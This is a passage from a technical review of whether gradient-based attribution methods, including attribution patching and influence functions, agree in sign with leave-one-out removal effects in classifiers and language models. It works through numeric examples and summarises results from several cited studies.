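Krishna and colleagues compared six methods. Four use gradients: raw gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages raw gradients over noisy copies of the input), gradient times input, and integrated gradients. The other two, LIME and KernelSHAP, use the model's outputs on altered inputs. LIME fits a linear model to these outputs and reports its coefficients, while KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. Neither is leave-one-out removal, so even a perfect count of their sign conflicts with gradients could differ from the count for leave-one-out removal.

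The models included a neural network and a logistic regression for each of two datasets, one with seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants (COMPAS) and one covering 1,000 loan applicants. Krishna and colleagues show the sign agreement between gradient and perturbation methods only in heatmaps, and they don't report a number for any such pair in their written results.

The written results describe a split among the gradient methods on COMPAS, which held for every measure, value of k and model. Raw gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. This split is expected from the simple example F = 2x, because the first group measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution.

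Disagreement in the neural networks was similar to that in the logistic regressions, or stronger. A logistic regression has no dips, because its output never changes direction as one feature rises. Where its disagreement was as strong as the neural network's, differences between sensitivity and contribution, or between baselines, could explain the disagreement without nonlinearity. Koenen and Wright similarly attribute most of the disagreement in their own comparison on COMPAS to baselines. They found high correlations between the methods other than raw gradients, even though the methods ranked features differently.

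The news results may overstate how much the methods disagree. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, with k = 11 words, "signed rank agreement" was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. A word counts toward this measure only if it has the same sign and the same position in both lists. Two methods that chose the same 11 words and agreed on every sign, but ordered the words at random, would score 1/11 on average, or about 0.09.

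The study could not compare the two families on photographs because the gradient methods scored single pixels while LIME and KernelSHAP scored larger regions. LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.954 and a sign agreement of 0.922, so they gave opposite signs to about 3% of the top regions, although both work by altering the input.

Removal methods can disagree with each other. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses the model 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, where X₁ and X₂ average zero. If X₁ is the only known feature, its effect is zero, because the unknown X₂ averages out. When all the other features are known too, as in leave-one-out, its effect is 3x₁x₂. Gradient times input also gives 3x₁x₂, so here it agrees with leave-one-out better than a removal method that considers X₁ alone does.

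For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods on the COMPAS network, Krishna and colleagues found negative rank correlations for some defendants. In these cases the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders, but rank correlation does not directly measure whether their signs agree. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) measures only the overlap between the methods' top words. Every pair that included gradient times input or integrated gradients was in the group with the least overlap.

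### Words in BERT

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods with leave-one-out. It uses versions of BERT, a 12-layer language model, that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Its leave-one-out test hides one token at a time and measures the change in the predicted class's logit.

They mainly studied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network. At each step, LRP divides a unit's score among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. Ancona and colleagues proved that a standard version of LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU. LRP needs additional rules for attention, because attention multiplies quantities that each depend on the input and passes some of them through softmax.

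You et al. tested two sets of LRP rules. AttnLRP splits the score equally between the attention weights and the values, then passes the attention weights' half back through softmax. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends the whole score through the values. The table shows the average Pearson correlation with leave-one-out on single sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB).

| Method | SST | IMDB |
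|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Attention rollout multiplies attention weights across layers and cannot give a negative score, so its scores contain no information about sign. The near-zero values for integrated gradients are harder to interpret because the researchers rescaled each text's scores to add up to one. If a text's scores originally had a negative total, rescaling would reverse the sign of every score and of the correlation, so positive and negative correlations could cancel in the average.

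On SST, leaving out the softmax step helped most in the second half of the network. Leaving it out in layers 7 to 12 raised AttnLRP's correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 from leaving it out in all 12 layers. Leaving it out in the first six layers gave only 0.29. Among single layers, changing the tenth helped most, raising the correlation to 0.32, while changing only the first or last made no difference.

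The pattern was weaker on IMDB and partly reversed. Leaving out softmax in the first seven, eight or nine layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, but leaving it out in only the last two layers lowered it to 0.20. The softmax rule therefore explains much of the mismatch on short sentences but little of it on long reviews.

You et al. suggest two reasons why the softmax step causes errors. When attention is spread evenly by default, LRP still assigns credit to words, even if removing any one of them would change almost nothing. And when several words have large but similar attention scores, the local slope can poorly predict the effect of removing one of them.

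The rule for products has a different problem, which is that the size of the scores depends on the order of multiplication. For example, x₁x₂x₃ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4 has an output of 24. If the network multiplies the first two inputs first, equal splitting gives them 6 each and the third 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. In either order, removing any one input reduces the output by 24, and gradient times input also gives 24 for each.

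A deletion test, in which researchers remove many words in order of their scores, measures something different from agreement with leave-one-out. You et al. measured the gap between removing the least important words first and removing the most important first. On IMDB, the gap was 6.75 for CP-LRP but only 3.14 for leave-one-out. As in the earlier attention example, leave-one-out can miss words that matter only after others have been removed.

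Deletion tests on text also create unnatural inputs. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, reduced this problem by hiding random words while fine-tuning RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on 16 datasets. Methods that hide words then generally identified important words better than gradient methods did. The test also hides words, which may favour those methods. Madsen and colleagues also note that most of the literature does not separate words with positive contributions from words with negative ones.

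### Tokens and passages in a prompt

Recent work on prompts for large language models mostly uses deletion tests too. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares gradient times input with removal on six models and seven prompts, and judges them partly by how quickly a response's score falls as the highest-ranked tokens are removed. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) also uses six models, and two of its new gradient-based scores beat established gradient methods on token-removal tests in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. These results concern which tokens matter most, and a method can rank tokens well but still get some of their signs wrong.

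Some tests of attribution methods cannot use negative scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares raw gradients, gradient times input and a removal method on Llama and Mistral models. Its test keeps each token with a probability based on that token's score, so scores must lie between 0 and 1. The paper's own gradient-based method also replaces negative contributions with zero.

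*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does keep the signs. It replaces the chosen prompt tokens with end-of-text tokens, measures the change in the log-probability of a fixed response, and divides that change among the tokens. To divide it, the method runs the model on both versions of the prompt and, at each operation, uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs, which is the average slope between them, instead of the slope at the original input.

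These scores can still differ in sign from leave-one-out, because they divide up the effect of masking all the chosen tokens together. In the earlier example f = −x − y + 1.5xy, each contributor has a removal effect of +0.5 when both are present. DeltaTrace splits the product equally, so each contributor scores −1 + 0.75 = −0.25. Both values are exact, but the removal effect measures masking one contributor alone, while the score is a share of the effect of masking both.

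Liang and colleagues tested seven methods on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with the model Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace scored best on their main deletion test in 10 of the tasks. Among the older approaches, a perturbation method beat AttnLRP on six tasks and lost on seven. The researchers did not count how often the methods gave a token opposite signs.

Such a count would be most practical for whole passages, like the documents a model consults before answering. *AttriBoT* (2024) scores each passage by R, with the log-probability of the response as the output. For a prompt with 50 passages, this takes only 51 forward passes. The result would still depend on what replaces a passage, since Schlegel and Hänsch found that changing the replacement could reverse the signs in flood images.

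## How well do gradients predict the effect of removing parts of a language model?

Gradient estimates are usually close to the measured effects of intervening on a single small component of a language model, such as an attention head. They are much worse for large components, such as the model's whole internal state at one position. In most documented failures, the estimate has the wrong size or misses the effect altogether. There is less evidence on how often its sign is wrong.

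### Patching one sentence

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its activation on a contrasting input. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses two prompts for GPT-2 small that differ in one name. The first is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is "Mary". In the second, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". The score M is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

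To find out how much one attention head contributes to "Mary":

1. Run the model on the first prompt, and record the score and the head's activation, a.
2. Run the model on the second prompt, and record the head's activation there, a′.
3. Run the model on the first prompt again with a′ in place of a, let the later layers recompute, and record the new score.

The effect of the patch is Δ = M(a′) − M(a). With a′ as the baseline, this is the removal effect with its sign reversed (Δ = −R). If the score falls from 3 to 1, then Δ = −2, and the head was adding 2 to the score.

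Activation patching repeats step 3 for every component. Attribution patching replaces step 3 with one backward pass on the first prompt, which gives the gradient of M with respect to every activation at once. With δ = a′ − a, the estimate for each component is

Δ̂ = ∇M · δ.

Suppose the head's activation is (2, 1) on the first prompt and (0, 2) on the second, so that δ = (−2, 1). If the gradient is (0.9, 0.2), the estimate is −1.8 + 0.2 = −1.6. If the true effect is −2, this estimate has the right sign but is too small in magnitude. An estimate of −0.02 would miss the effect, and one of +0.5 would have the wrong sign.

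If the estimate Δ̂ and the true effect Δ have opposite signs, the error is |Δ| + |Δ̂|, which is larger than |Δ|. Any estimate with an error smaller than |Δ| therefore has the right sign.

Nanda calculates that attribution patching can score every head in GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt about 30,000 times faster than activation patching.

### Early tests

In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, the two methods agreed well for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but poorly for the first layer of neurons and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

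One cause is normalisation. The model rescales the residual stream to a fixed size before a layer processes it, so stretching the stream without changing its direction has no effect. The gradient along the stream's direction is therefore zero. When a patch replaces the whole stream, attribution patching leaves out the part of the change that lies along that direction.

This can give the gradient estimate the wrong sign. Suppose the stream is (1, 0), the patch replaces it with (0, 1), and the score is the first number plus half the second, once the stream is rescaled to length 1. The patch lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, so Δ = −0.5. But the gradient at (1, 0) is (0, 0.5), because changing the first number alone changes only the stream's length, which the rescaling removes. With δ = (−1, 1), the estimate is +0.5. Along the path from one stream to the other, the score first rises to 1.12 and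 then falls. Patching one head usually changes the stream much less than this, which makes the problem smaller.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found a much weaker match between the two methods when they patched the connections between components in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The gradient estimates explained about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27), and the best-fit line had a slope of 0.531.

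The low slope reflects scatter more than a general overestimate, though they took it to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope of a least-squares line equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the estimates and the measured effects must have had almost the same spread.

Syed and colleagues also examined the connection with the largest estimate. Patching it raised the score slightly, and the gradient correctly predicted a rise but overestimated it. As they gradually moved the activation from its original value to the patched one, the score followed a concave curve. If the curve had bent further, the score would have ended below its starting point, and the estimate would have had the wrong sign.

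Despite the weak fit, the largest estimates were good at identifying connections that earlier studies had found important. On two of three tasks, they did better than ACDC, an automated method that uses real patches. But Syed and colleagues ranked the connections by absolute value, so these results don't show whether the estimates had the right signs.

They also point out that the gradient is useless for some scores, such as the commonly used KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original model's. With no patch, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so every gradient is also zero and attribution patching estimates every effect as zero.

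### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. They tested Pythia language models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters.

The first is saturated attention. If only one position's attention score changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. If a patch lowers the score from 6 to −2, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. But the curve's slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the estimated change is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, which has the right sign but misses nearly all of the effect.

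Kramár and colleagues address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after them. An attention score depends on how well a query vector from one position matches a key vector from another. They calculate how patching each query or key would change the weights, then multiply those changes by the gradient with respect to the weights. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes. The recomputed weights still sum to one, so the method does not rely on changes that softmax makes impossible.

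The second failure is cancellation, which occurs when a component's direct effect on the output is nearly cancelled by its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is +0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is about zero, and the component seems not to matter. Kramár and colleagues discuss only effects missed in this way, but a larger error can reverse the sign. With a 20% overestimate, the estimated total is 1.00 − 1.08 = −0.08.

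Repeating the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient blocked through a different layer each time, helps find components whose direct and indirect effects cancel. Blocking a layer that carries part of the indirect effect disturbs the cancellation, so the component's estimated effect grows. Of the three neurons whose estimates improved most, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its improvement needs another explanation.

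The complete method, AtP*, combines both remedies. It averages the absolute values of the estimates from the different backward passes, so it can show that a component matters but not whether it helps or harms. Kramár and colleagues discard the sign deliberately, because they use the estimates only to choose which components to actually patch. Patching will correct a large estimate with the wrong sign, but a component with an estimate near zero may never be patched.

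### Where the error comes from

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang analysed the error of attribution patching with the second-order expansion used earlier for the quadratic example. For an activation that is a list of numbers, it becomes

Δ − Δ̂ = ½δᵀHδ + Φ.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, and δᵀHδ is the curvature of the score at a toward a′. The remainder Φ contains the terms of third order and higher. If the curvature changes at a rate of at most L along the path, then |Φ| is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ.

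The Hessian-vector correction adds ½δᵀHδ to the estimate. Computing this term requires only the product Hδ, not the whole matrix H. A first backward pass gives the gradient, and a second backward pass, starting from the gradient's dot product with δ, gives Hδ. The whole calculation takes about three times as long as attribution patching.

Most of this curvature comes from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Using the neuron's own curvature for the correction gave errors above 750%, far worse than making no correction. Knowing that an activation function has a dip is therefore not enough to predict where the gradient will fail.

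The accuracy of the gradient estimate also depends on where researchers patch a neuron. Replacing its value just before the activation function has the same effect as making the corresponding replacement just after it, but the gradient estimates of that effect differ. On Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for patches before the function and 4.3% for patches after it.

The GELU example shows why. At z = −1.5 with a baseline of zero, the removal effect is −0.100, but gradient times input gives +0.191. Measuring the neuron after the GELU corrects the sign. The activation there is −0.100 and its baseline is GELU(0) = 0, so if the output is the neuron's activation, gradient times difference is exactly −0.100.

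### When the curvature term changes the sign

The reliability score introduced earlier becomes

ρ = |½δᵀHδ| / |Δ̂|.

The second-order estimate, Δ̂ + ½δᵀHδ, adds a curvature term to the gradient term Δ̂. If the two terms have the same sign, the estimate equals Δ̂(1 + ρ), which always has the same sign as Δ̂. If they have opposite signs, it equals Δ̂(1 − ρ), which has the opposite sign to Δ̂ only when the score ρ is greater than 1.

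Attention head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (L4H11), which detects repeated words, shows why both conditions matter. On the task of choosing between two names, its true effect was 0.765, the gradient estimate was 0.174 and the corrected estimate was 0.404. The curvature term is therefore 0.230 and the score is 0.230 / 0.174 = 1.32. The score is above 1, but the curvature term adds to the gradient estimate instead of opposing it. The gradient estimate was less than a quarter of the true effect.

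This error in size could easily cause a researcher to miss L4H11 by checking only the 20 top-ranked heads. The head had the seventh-largest true effect of 144, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. These rankings are only weak evidence about whether the estimated effect had the right sign, because Zhang and Wang rank heads by their average absolute effects over many prompts. The sign could have been wrong on some of the prompts.

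A low score does not guarantee the right sign either. In the earlier example of a suppressed substitute, the score is zero but the gradient has the wrong sign. To guarantee the sign, the second-order estimate would have to agree with Δ̂ and be larger than the remainder. Zhang and Wang estimated the limit on the remainder from three points along each path. The actual remainder stayed within that limit in 82% of cases for GPT-2 and 95% for Gemma-2-2B.

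### Gains from the correction, and a failure

The next table shows some of Zhang and Wang's results for attention heads. Each error is an average over the five heads with the largest true effects, given as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step method divides the path from a to a′ into five equal parts and applies the correction in each.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
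|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2, choosing a later year | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a later year | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The five-step correction removed over 80% of the error when GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B chose a name. It did about as well as integrated gradients with the same amount of compute on most of the smaller models' tasks. GIM, the modified backward pass described earlier, had larger errors than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, although it was designed to find circuits, not to estimate the effects of single heads.

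On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang explain that the patch moved the activations too far for a second-order approximation to hold. For example, if the score is 1 − e^(−3t), where t goes from 0 (no patch) to 1 (the full patch), the true effect is 0.95. The gradient term is 3 and the curvature term is −4.5, so the one-step estimate is −1.5. The gradient alone overestimates the effect, but the corrected estimate has a larger error and the wrong sign. Applying the correction over five steps gives 0.88.

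With K steps, the limit on the remainder shrinks by a factor of K². Going from five steps to ten should therefore cut the limit to a quarter, but on Pythia-410M the error stayed close to 18%. On the factual task in Llama-3.1-8B, the correction barely helped. Some of the error in these cases may come from something other than smooth curvature, such as an abrupt change along the path.

Researchers can save computation by correcting only the components with high reliability scores. On GPT-2's name task, this gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

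### Errors that repeat

In October 2026, Zhang, Zheng and Wang's *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* showed that the errors follow patterns. On a single prompt, many components often have errors with the same sign. When the errors for neurons in Gemma-2-9B were grouped by prompt and layer, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign in 43% to 51% of the groups, depending on the task.

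A few real patches can therefore correct many other estimates. Zhang and colleagues patch 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer. They use 64 of these patches on a sample that includes neurons with small and large estimates, and add the sample's median error to the estimate for every unpatched neuron. They use the other 192 to replace the largest remaining estimates with exact values. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

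The sample has to be representative. When the median error came instead from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, the correction nearly doubled the average error on two of the three tasks.

The error in a component's estimate also tends to recur from one prompt to the next. For two Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 real patches on attention heads across 50 prompts. They then used each patched head's average error to correct its average estimate on 100 new prompts, without further patches. On factual questions, this reduced the error in the average estimates by 75% to 79%.

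On the name task, the same method raised the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers chose which heads to patch on each prompt by the size of the heads' estimates, so the measured errors may not have been typical. A correction to an average helps only if it has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice as large. If the average error is +0.10, any correction between 0 and +0.20 helps, while −0.05 or +0.25 makes the estimate worse.

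The components' errors share a sign even when their effects differ in sign. With the error defined as e = Δ − Δ̂, the estimate has the wrong sign only when the true effect Δ lies between 0 and e. If every error on a prompt is +0.010, a component with a true effect of +0.004 has an estimate of −0.006, which has the wrong sign. A component with a true effect of −0.004 has an estimate of −0.014, which has the right sign but the wrong size. When the errors are all positive, only positive effects smaller than the error can have their signs reversed, and adding the shared error back to the estimates corrects them.

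### Self-repair and negative heads

The backup heads in GPT-2 small, described earlier, are an example of self-repair. They stand in for the name movers, which copy the right name to the output. Other heads, called negative name movers, lower the right name's score.

Removing a negative head raises the score, so its removal effect is negative, and a gradient that predicts a negative effect has the correct sign.

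Nanda reports that zeroing the name mover L9H9 makes a later backup head directly contribute more to the right name's score and a later negative head directly lower that score by less. Both changes make the name mover look less important than its direct effect suggests.

Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the score directly, a negative head subtracts half of whatever the name mover adds, and a backup adds 1 only when the name mover is gone. Removing the name mover takes away its 3, but the negative head stops subtracting 1.5 and the backup adds 1, so the removal effect is 0.5. Gradient times difference is 1.5, because it includes the negative head's proportional response but not the backup, which is off while the name mover is present. This estimate has the right sign but is three times too large. If the backup added 2, the removal effect would be −0.5 and the estimate would still be 1.5, so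 its sign would be wrong, as with the suppressed substitute.

Gradients can also overestimate the effect of the backup heads themselves. Nanda found that real patches showed little effect for these heads, while attribution patching gave them large estimates. The heads' attention changes with the activation, and these changes cancel out over the full patch, but the slope at the start can still be steep. Nanda considers this partly an advantage, because the gradient highlights a head that a real patch would miss, "even if not in the correct direction".

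The direction of the patch also affects the results when heads back each other up. Nanda mostly inserts activations from the prompt whose correct answer is "Mary" into a run on the prompt whose correct answer is "John". If either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", inserting one restores that answer, but removing one from the original run has no effect. The reverse happens if both heads are necessary, since removing either one loses the answer and inserting only one doesn't restore it. The gradients can also differ, because they are computed on a different run.

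A head's attention pattern does not show the sign of its effect. Zhang and Wang show two heads that attend strongly to the correct name, L10H7 with 74% of its attention and L9H9 with 85%. They label L10H7 a name mover and L9H9 a negative name mover, but Nanda describes L9H9 as a name mover, so the labels appear to be swapped.

### How many signs are wrong?

Zhang and Wang do not count wrong signs, but the error sizes they report put an upper limit on how many there were, because a sign can be wrong only if the error is larger than the effect. They tested whether the reliability score could identify errors above 50% in 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A score above 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates. Of the flagged estimates, 36% had an error above 50%, and these accounted for 89% of all such errors. About 16% of all estimates (0.40 × 0.36 / 0.89) therefore had an error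 above 50%, so at most about 16% had the wrong sign. The true share is probably lower, since many of these errors may have been below 100%.

In Zhang and colleagues' results for neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the absolute errors of plain attribution patching added up to between 1.4% and 1.8% of the total absolute effect, depending on the task. A neuron whose predicted sign is wrong has an error larger than its effect, so together such neurons must account for less than 2% of the total absolute effect in their layer, on average. There could still be many of them, because an error shared across a layer can reverse the signs of many tiny effects.

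These limits apply to single heads and neurons. For the residual stream in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 45%, which guarantees the right sign for only half of the estimates.

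## What changes when the contributor is a training example?

A training example affects a model's output only through the trained parameters, so measuring the effect of removing it requires training a second model without it. The gradient must measure how the trained model's output would change if the example were weighted slightly more or less in training. Retraining also adds a source of error because two runs on the same data can produce different models. A small removal effect may therefore change sign from one measurement to the next.

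### Leave-one-out retraining and influence functions

Suppose training on n examples finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss J(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Leave-one-out retraining drops one example z, minimises the loss on the rest, and compares the two models' losses on a test example.

An influence function replaces the retraining with a derivative. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the idea from robust statistics. They assume that J is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum. Give z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ). At the new minimum, θ̂ + Δ, the gradient of this sum is zero:

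∇J(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

Since θ̂ was the old minimum, ∇J(θ̂) = 0. For a small ε, the first term is therefore about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. The second term is about ε∇L(z, θ̂). Solving for the shift gives

Δ ≈ −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂) ε.

Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. Multiplying the resulting shift by the gradient of the test loss gives

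change in test loss on removal ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

When the contributor is a training example, its level is its weight in training, and the baseline is a weight of zero. If the output F is the negative of the test loss, so that higher is better, the left-hand side is the removal effect R and the right-hand side is gradient times difference.

To save computation, some methods leave out H⁻¹ and compare only the two gradients, which can change the sign. Koh and Liang show this with a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the same label as the test image seemed helpful, and every other image seemed harmful. This happens because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images cannot be negative. With H⁻¹ included, many images with the same label were harmful.

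### A sign error by hand

Suppose a model estimates the mean of 0, 0, 0 and 4 by minimising the average squared error, so its estimate is 1. The test value is 0.6 and the test loss is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The influence estimate for removing the 4 takes four steps:

1. The gradient of the loss on the 4 is 2(1 − 4) = −6.
2. The second derivative of the average loss is H = 2.
3. The predicted shift in the estimate is ¼ × (−6) / 2 = −0.75.
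4. The gradient of the test loss is 2(1 − 0.6) = 0.8, so the predicted change in the test loss is 0.8 × (−0.75) = −0.6.

Removing the 4 actually moves the estimate to 0 and raises the test loss by 0.2, to 0.36. The prediction has the wrong sign, and it is also impossible because it would make the squared error negative, at −0.44.

To see what went wrong, suppose the 4 has weight w and each zero keeps a weight of 1. The estimate is then 4w/(3 + w).

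| Weight of the 4 | Estimate | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.360 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.085 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.001 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.160 |

Including the 4 helps, because the estimate is too low without it, but its weight is too high. The best weight is about 0.53. With minus the test loss as the output, gradient times difference is −0.6 and R is +0.2. This is the reverse of the case in which a small increase in a contributor helps but its presence does harm.

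That opposite case cannot occur here. The estimate moves steadily from 0 to 1 as w rises, so the test score has a single peak, at 0.6. The case also cannot occur in ordinary linear regression with squared test error, because changing one example's weight moves the parameters along a straight line.

The opposite disagreement requires a dip in the score. Suppose 0 and 1.2 both count as right answers, and the score is minus the distance to the nearer one. At the estimate of 1, the score is −0.2, and giving the 4 more weight would improve it by moving the estimate towards 1.2. Removing the 4 would also improve the score, to 0, by moving the estimate to 0. The gradient is therefore +0.75 and the removal effect is −0.2. Neural networks can produce either kind of disagreement, since their parameters need not move in a straight line and their test losses need not be convex.

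The influence estimate makes two approximations, and correcting only one would not fix the sign in the first example. The first approximation puts the parameter shift at −0.75, when the true shift is −1. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) gives a more accurate formula for convex models, which uses the Hessian without the removed point. That Hessian is 1.5 here, so the shift becomes ¼ × (−6) / 1.5 = −1, which is exact. But multiplying this shift by the test gradient gives −0.8, which is even further from the true change in test loss. The second approximation treats the test loss as a straight line. Putting the approximate parameter estimate of 0.25 into the real test loss gives 0.1225, which is still a fall. Making both corrections gives the true change of +0.2.

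Such errors become rarer as the dataset grows. In the example, the sign is wrong for any test value between 0.5 and 1. With 999 zeros and one 4, it would be wrong only between 0.002 and 0.004.

Published influence scores also differ in sign convention. Koh and Liang report the effect of increasing an example's weight, which is +2.4 for the 4. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues use the formula for decreasing it, which gives −2.4, and note the reversal in a footnote.

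### From logistic regression to neural networks

Koh and Liang compared influence estimates with actual retraining for a logistic regression on the ten MNIST digits. For a misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely.

Another test used a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, whose loss is not convex and whose training had not fully converged. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.86. The test favoured the method because the selected images had large predicted effects and each retraining run started from the already trained network instead of from scratch.

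In Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, the match is much worse for neural networks. The paper divides the mismatch into five parts:

- **Starting point.** Retraining starts from the original initial parameters, while an influence function describes small changes around the finished ones. A network has many minima, so the two can end in different places.
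- **Damping.** The Hessian of a network often has no usable inverse, so researchers add a constant λ to its diagonal. This has the same effect as penalising movement away from the finished parameters.
- **Unfinished training.** Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Some of the change after retraining then comes from training for longer, not from the missing example.
- **Linearisation.** The method replaces a curve with a straight line, as in the mean example.
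- **Solver error.** Computing H⁻¹ exactly is too expensive, so researchers approximate it.

Bae and colleagues found that the first three were the largest in every network they tested. They call these three gaps instead of errors because the differences come from measuring something other than the effect of leave-one-out removal. They conclude that influence functions estimate that other quantity well.

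### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues define the question with the proximal Bregman response function. Let θₛ be the finished parameters, whether or not training converged, and let f(θ, x) be the model's prediction for input x. To remove example z, find the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to those of the finished model. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new prediction lies above its straight-line approximation at the old one. For squared error, D is the squared difference between the two predictions. The second term favors a higher loss on z, to undo what the model learned from z. The third keeps the parameters close to their current values.

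In the mean example with λ = 0, this becomes (θ − 1)² − ¼(θ − 4)², which is minimised at θ = 0. Retraining also gives θ = 0, so the wrong sign comes entirely from linearisation error. In larger models, Bae and colleagues usually found this error to be small.

The idea was tested by deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table shows how well influence estimates correlated with three measures of the change in test loss on MNIST.

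| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from finished parameters | Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 examples, two unrelated quantities have a correlation beyond ±0.44 about one time in 20, so most of the correlations for retraining are consistent with no relationship. The correlation of −0.55 probably reflects a few extreme examples, since the rank correlation for that network was 0.01. The correlations with the Bregman response are far too high to be chance, although for LeNet the rank correlation was only 0.52.

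Influence functions agree with the Bregman response partly because Bae and colleagues designed it to share the features that separate influence functions from retraining. This agreement does not help a developer who wants to know what would have happened if a document had never been in the training data. Bae and colleagues argue that most users have other aims, such as finding mislabelled examples, for which the Bregman response works just as well.

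Influence scores can also identify relevant data without predicting the effect of removing each example. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with and without all the sentences showing a certain grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm where the models had learned it. They then checked whether three influence methods picked out those sentences. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

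*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that researchers should define the quantity they want before choosing an approximation. In the systems it studies, what the model learns affects which data it receives next. Removing one example can therefore change later examples too, so "everything else the same" has no single meaning.

### Further training of the finished model

People who download a model often can't retrain it from scratch because they don't have the code or computing power that produced it. For such cases, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose further training as the standard of comparison. This means training the finished model further, once on all the data and once without the example, and comparing the two resulting models.

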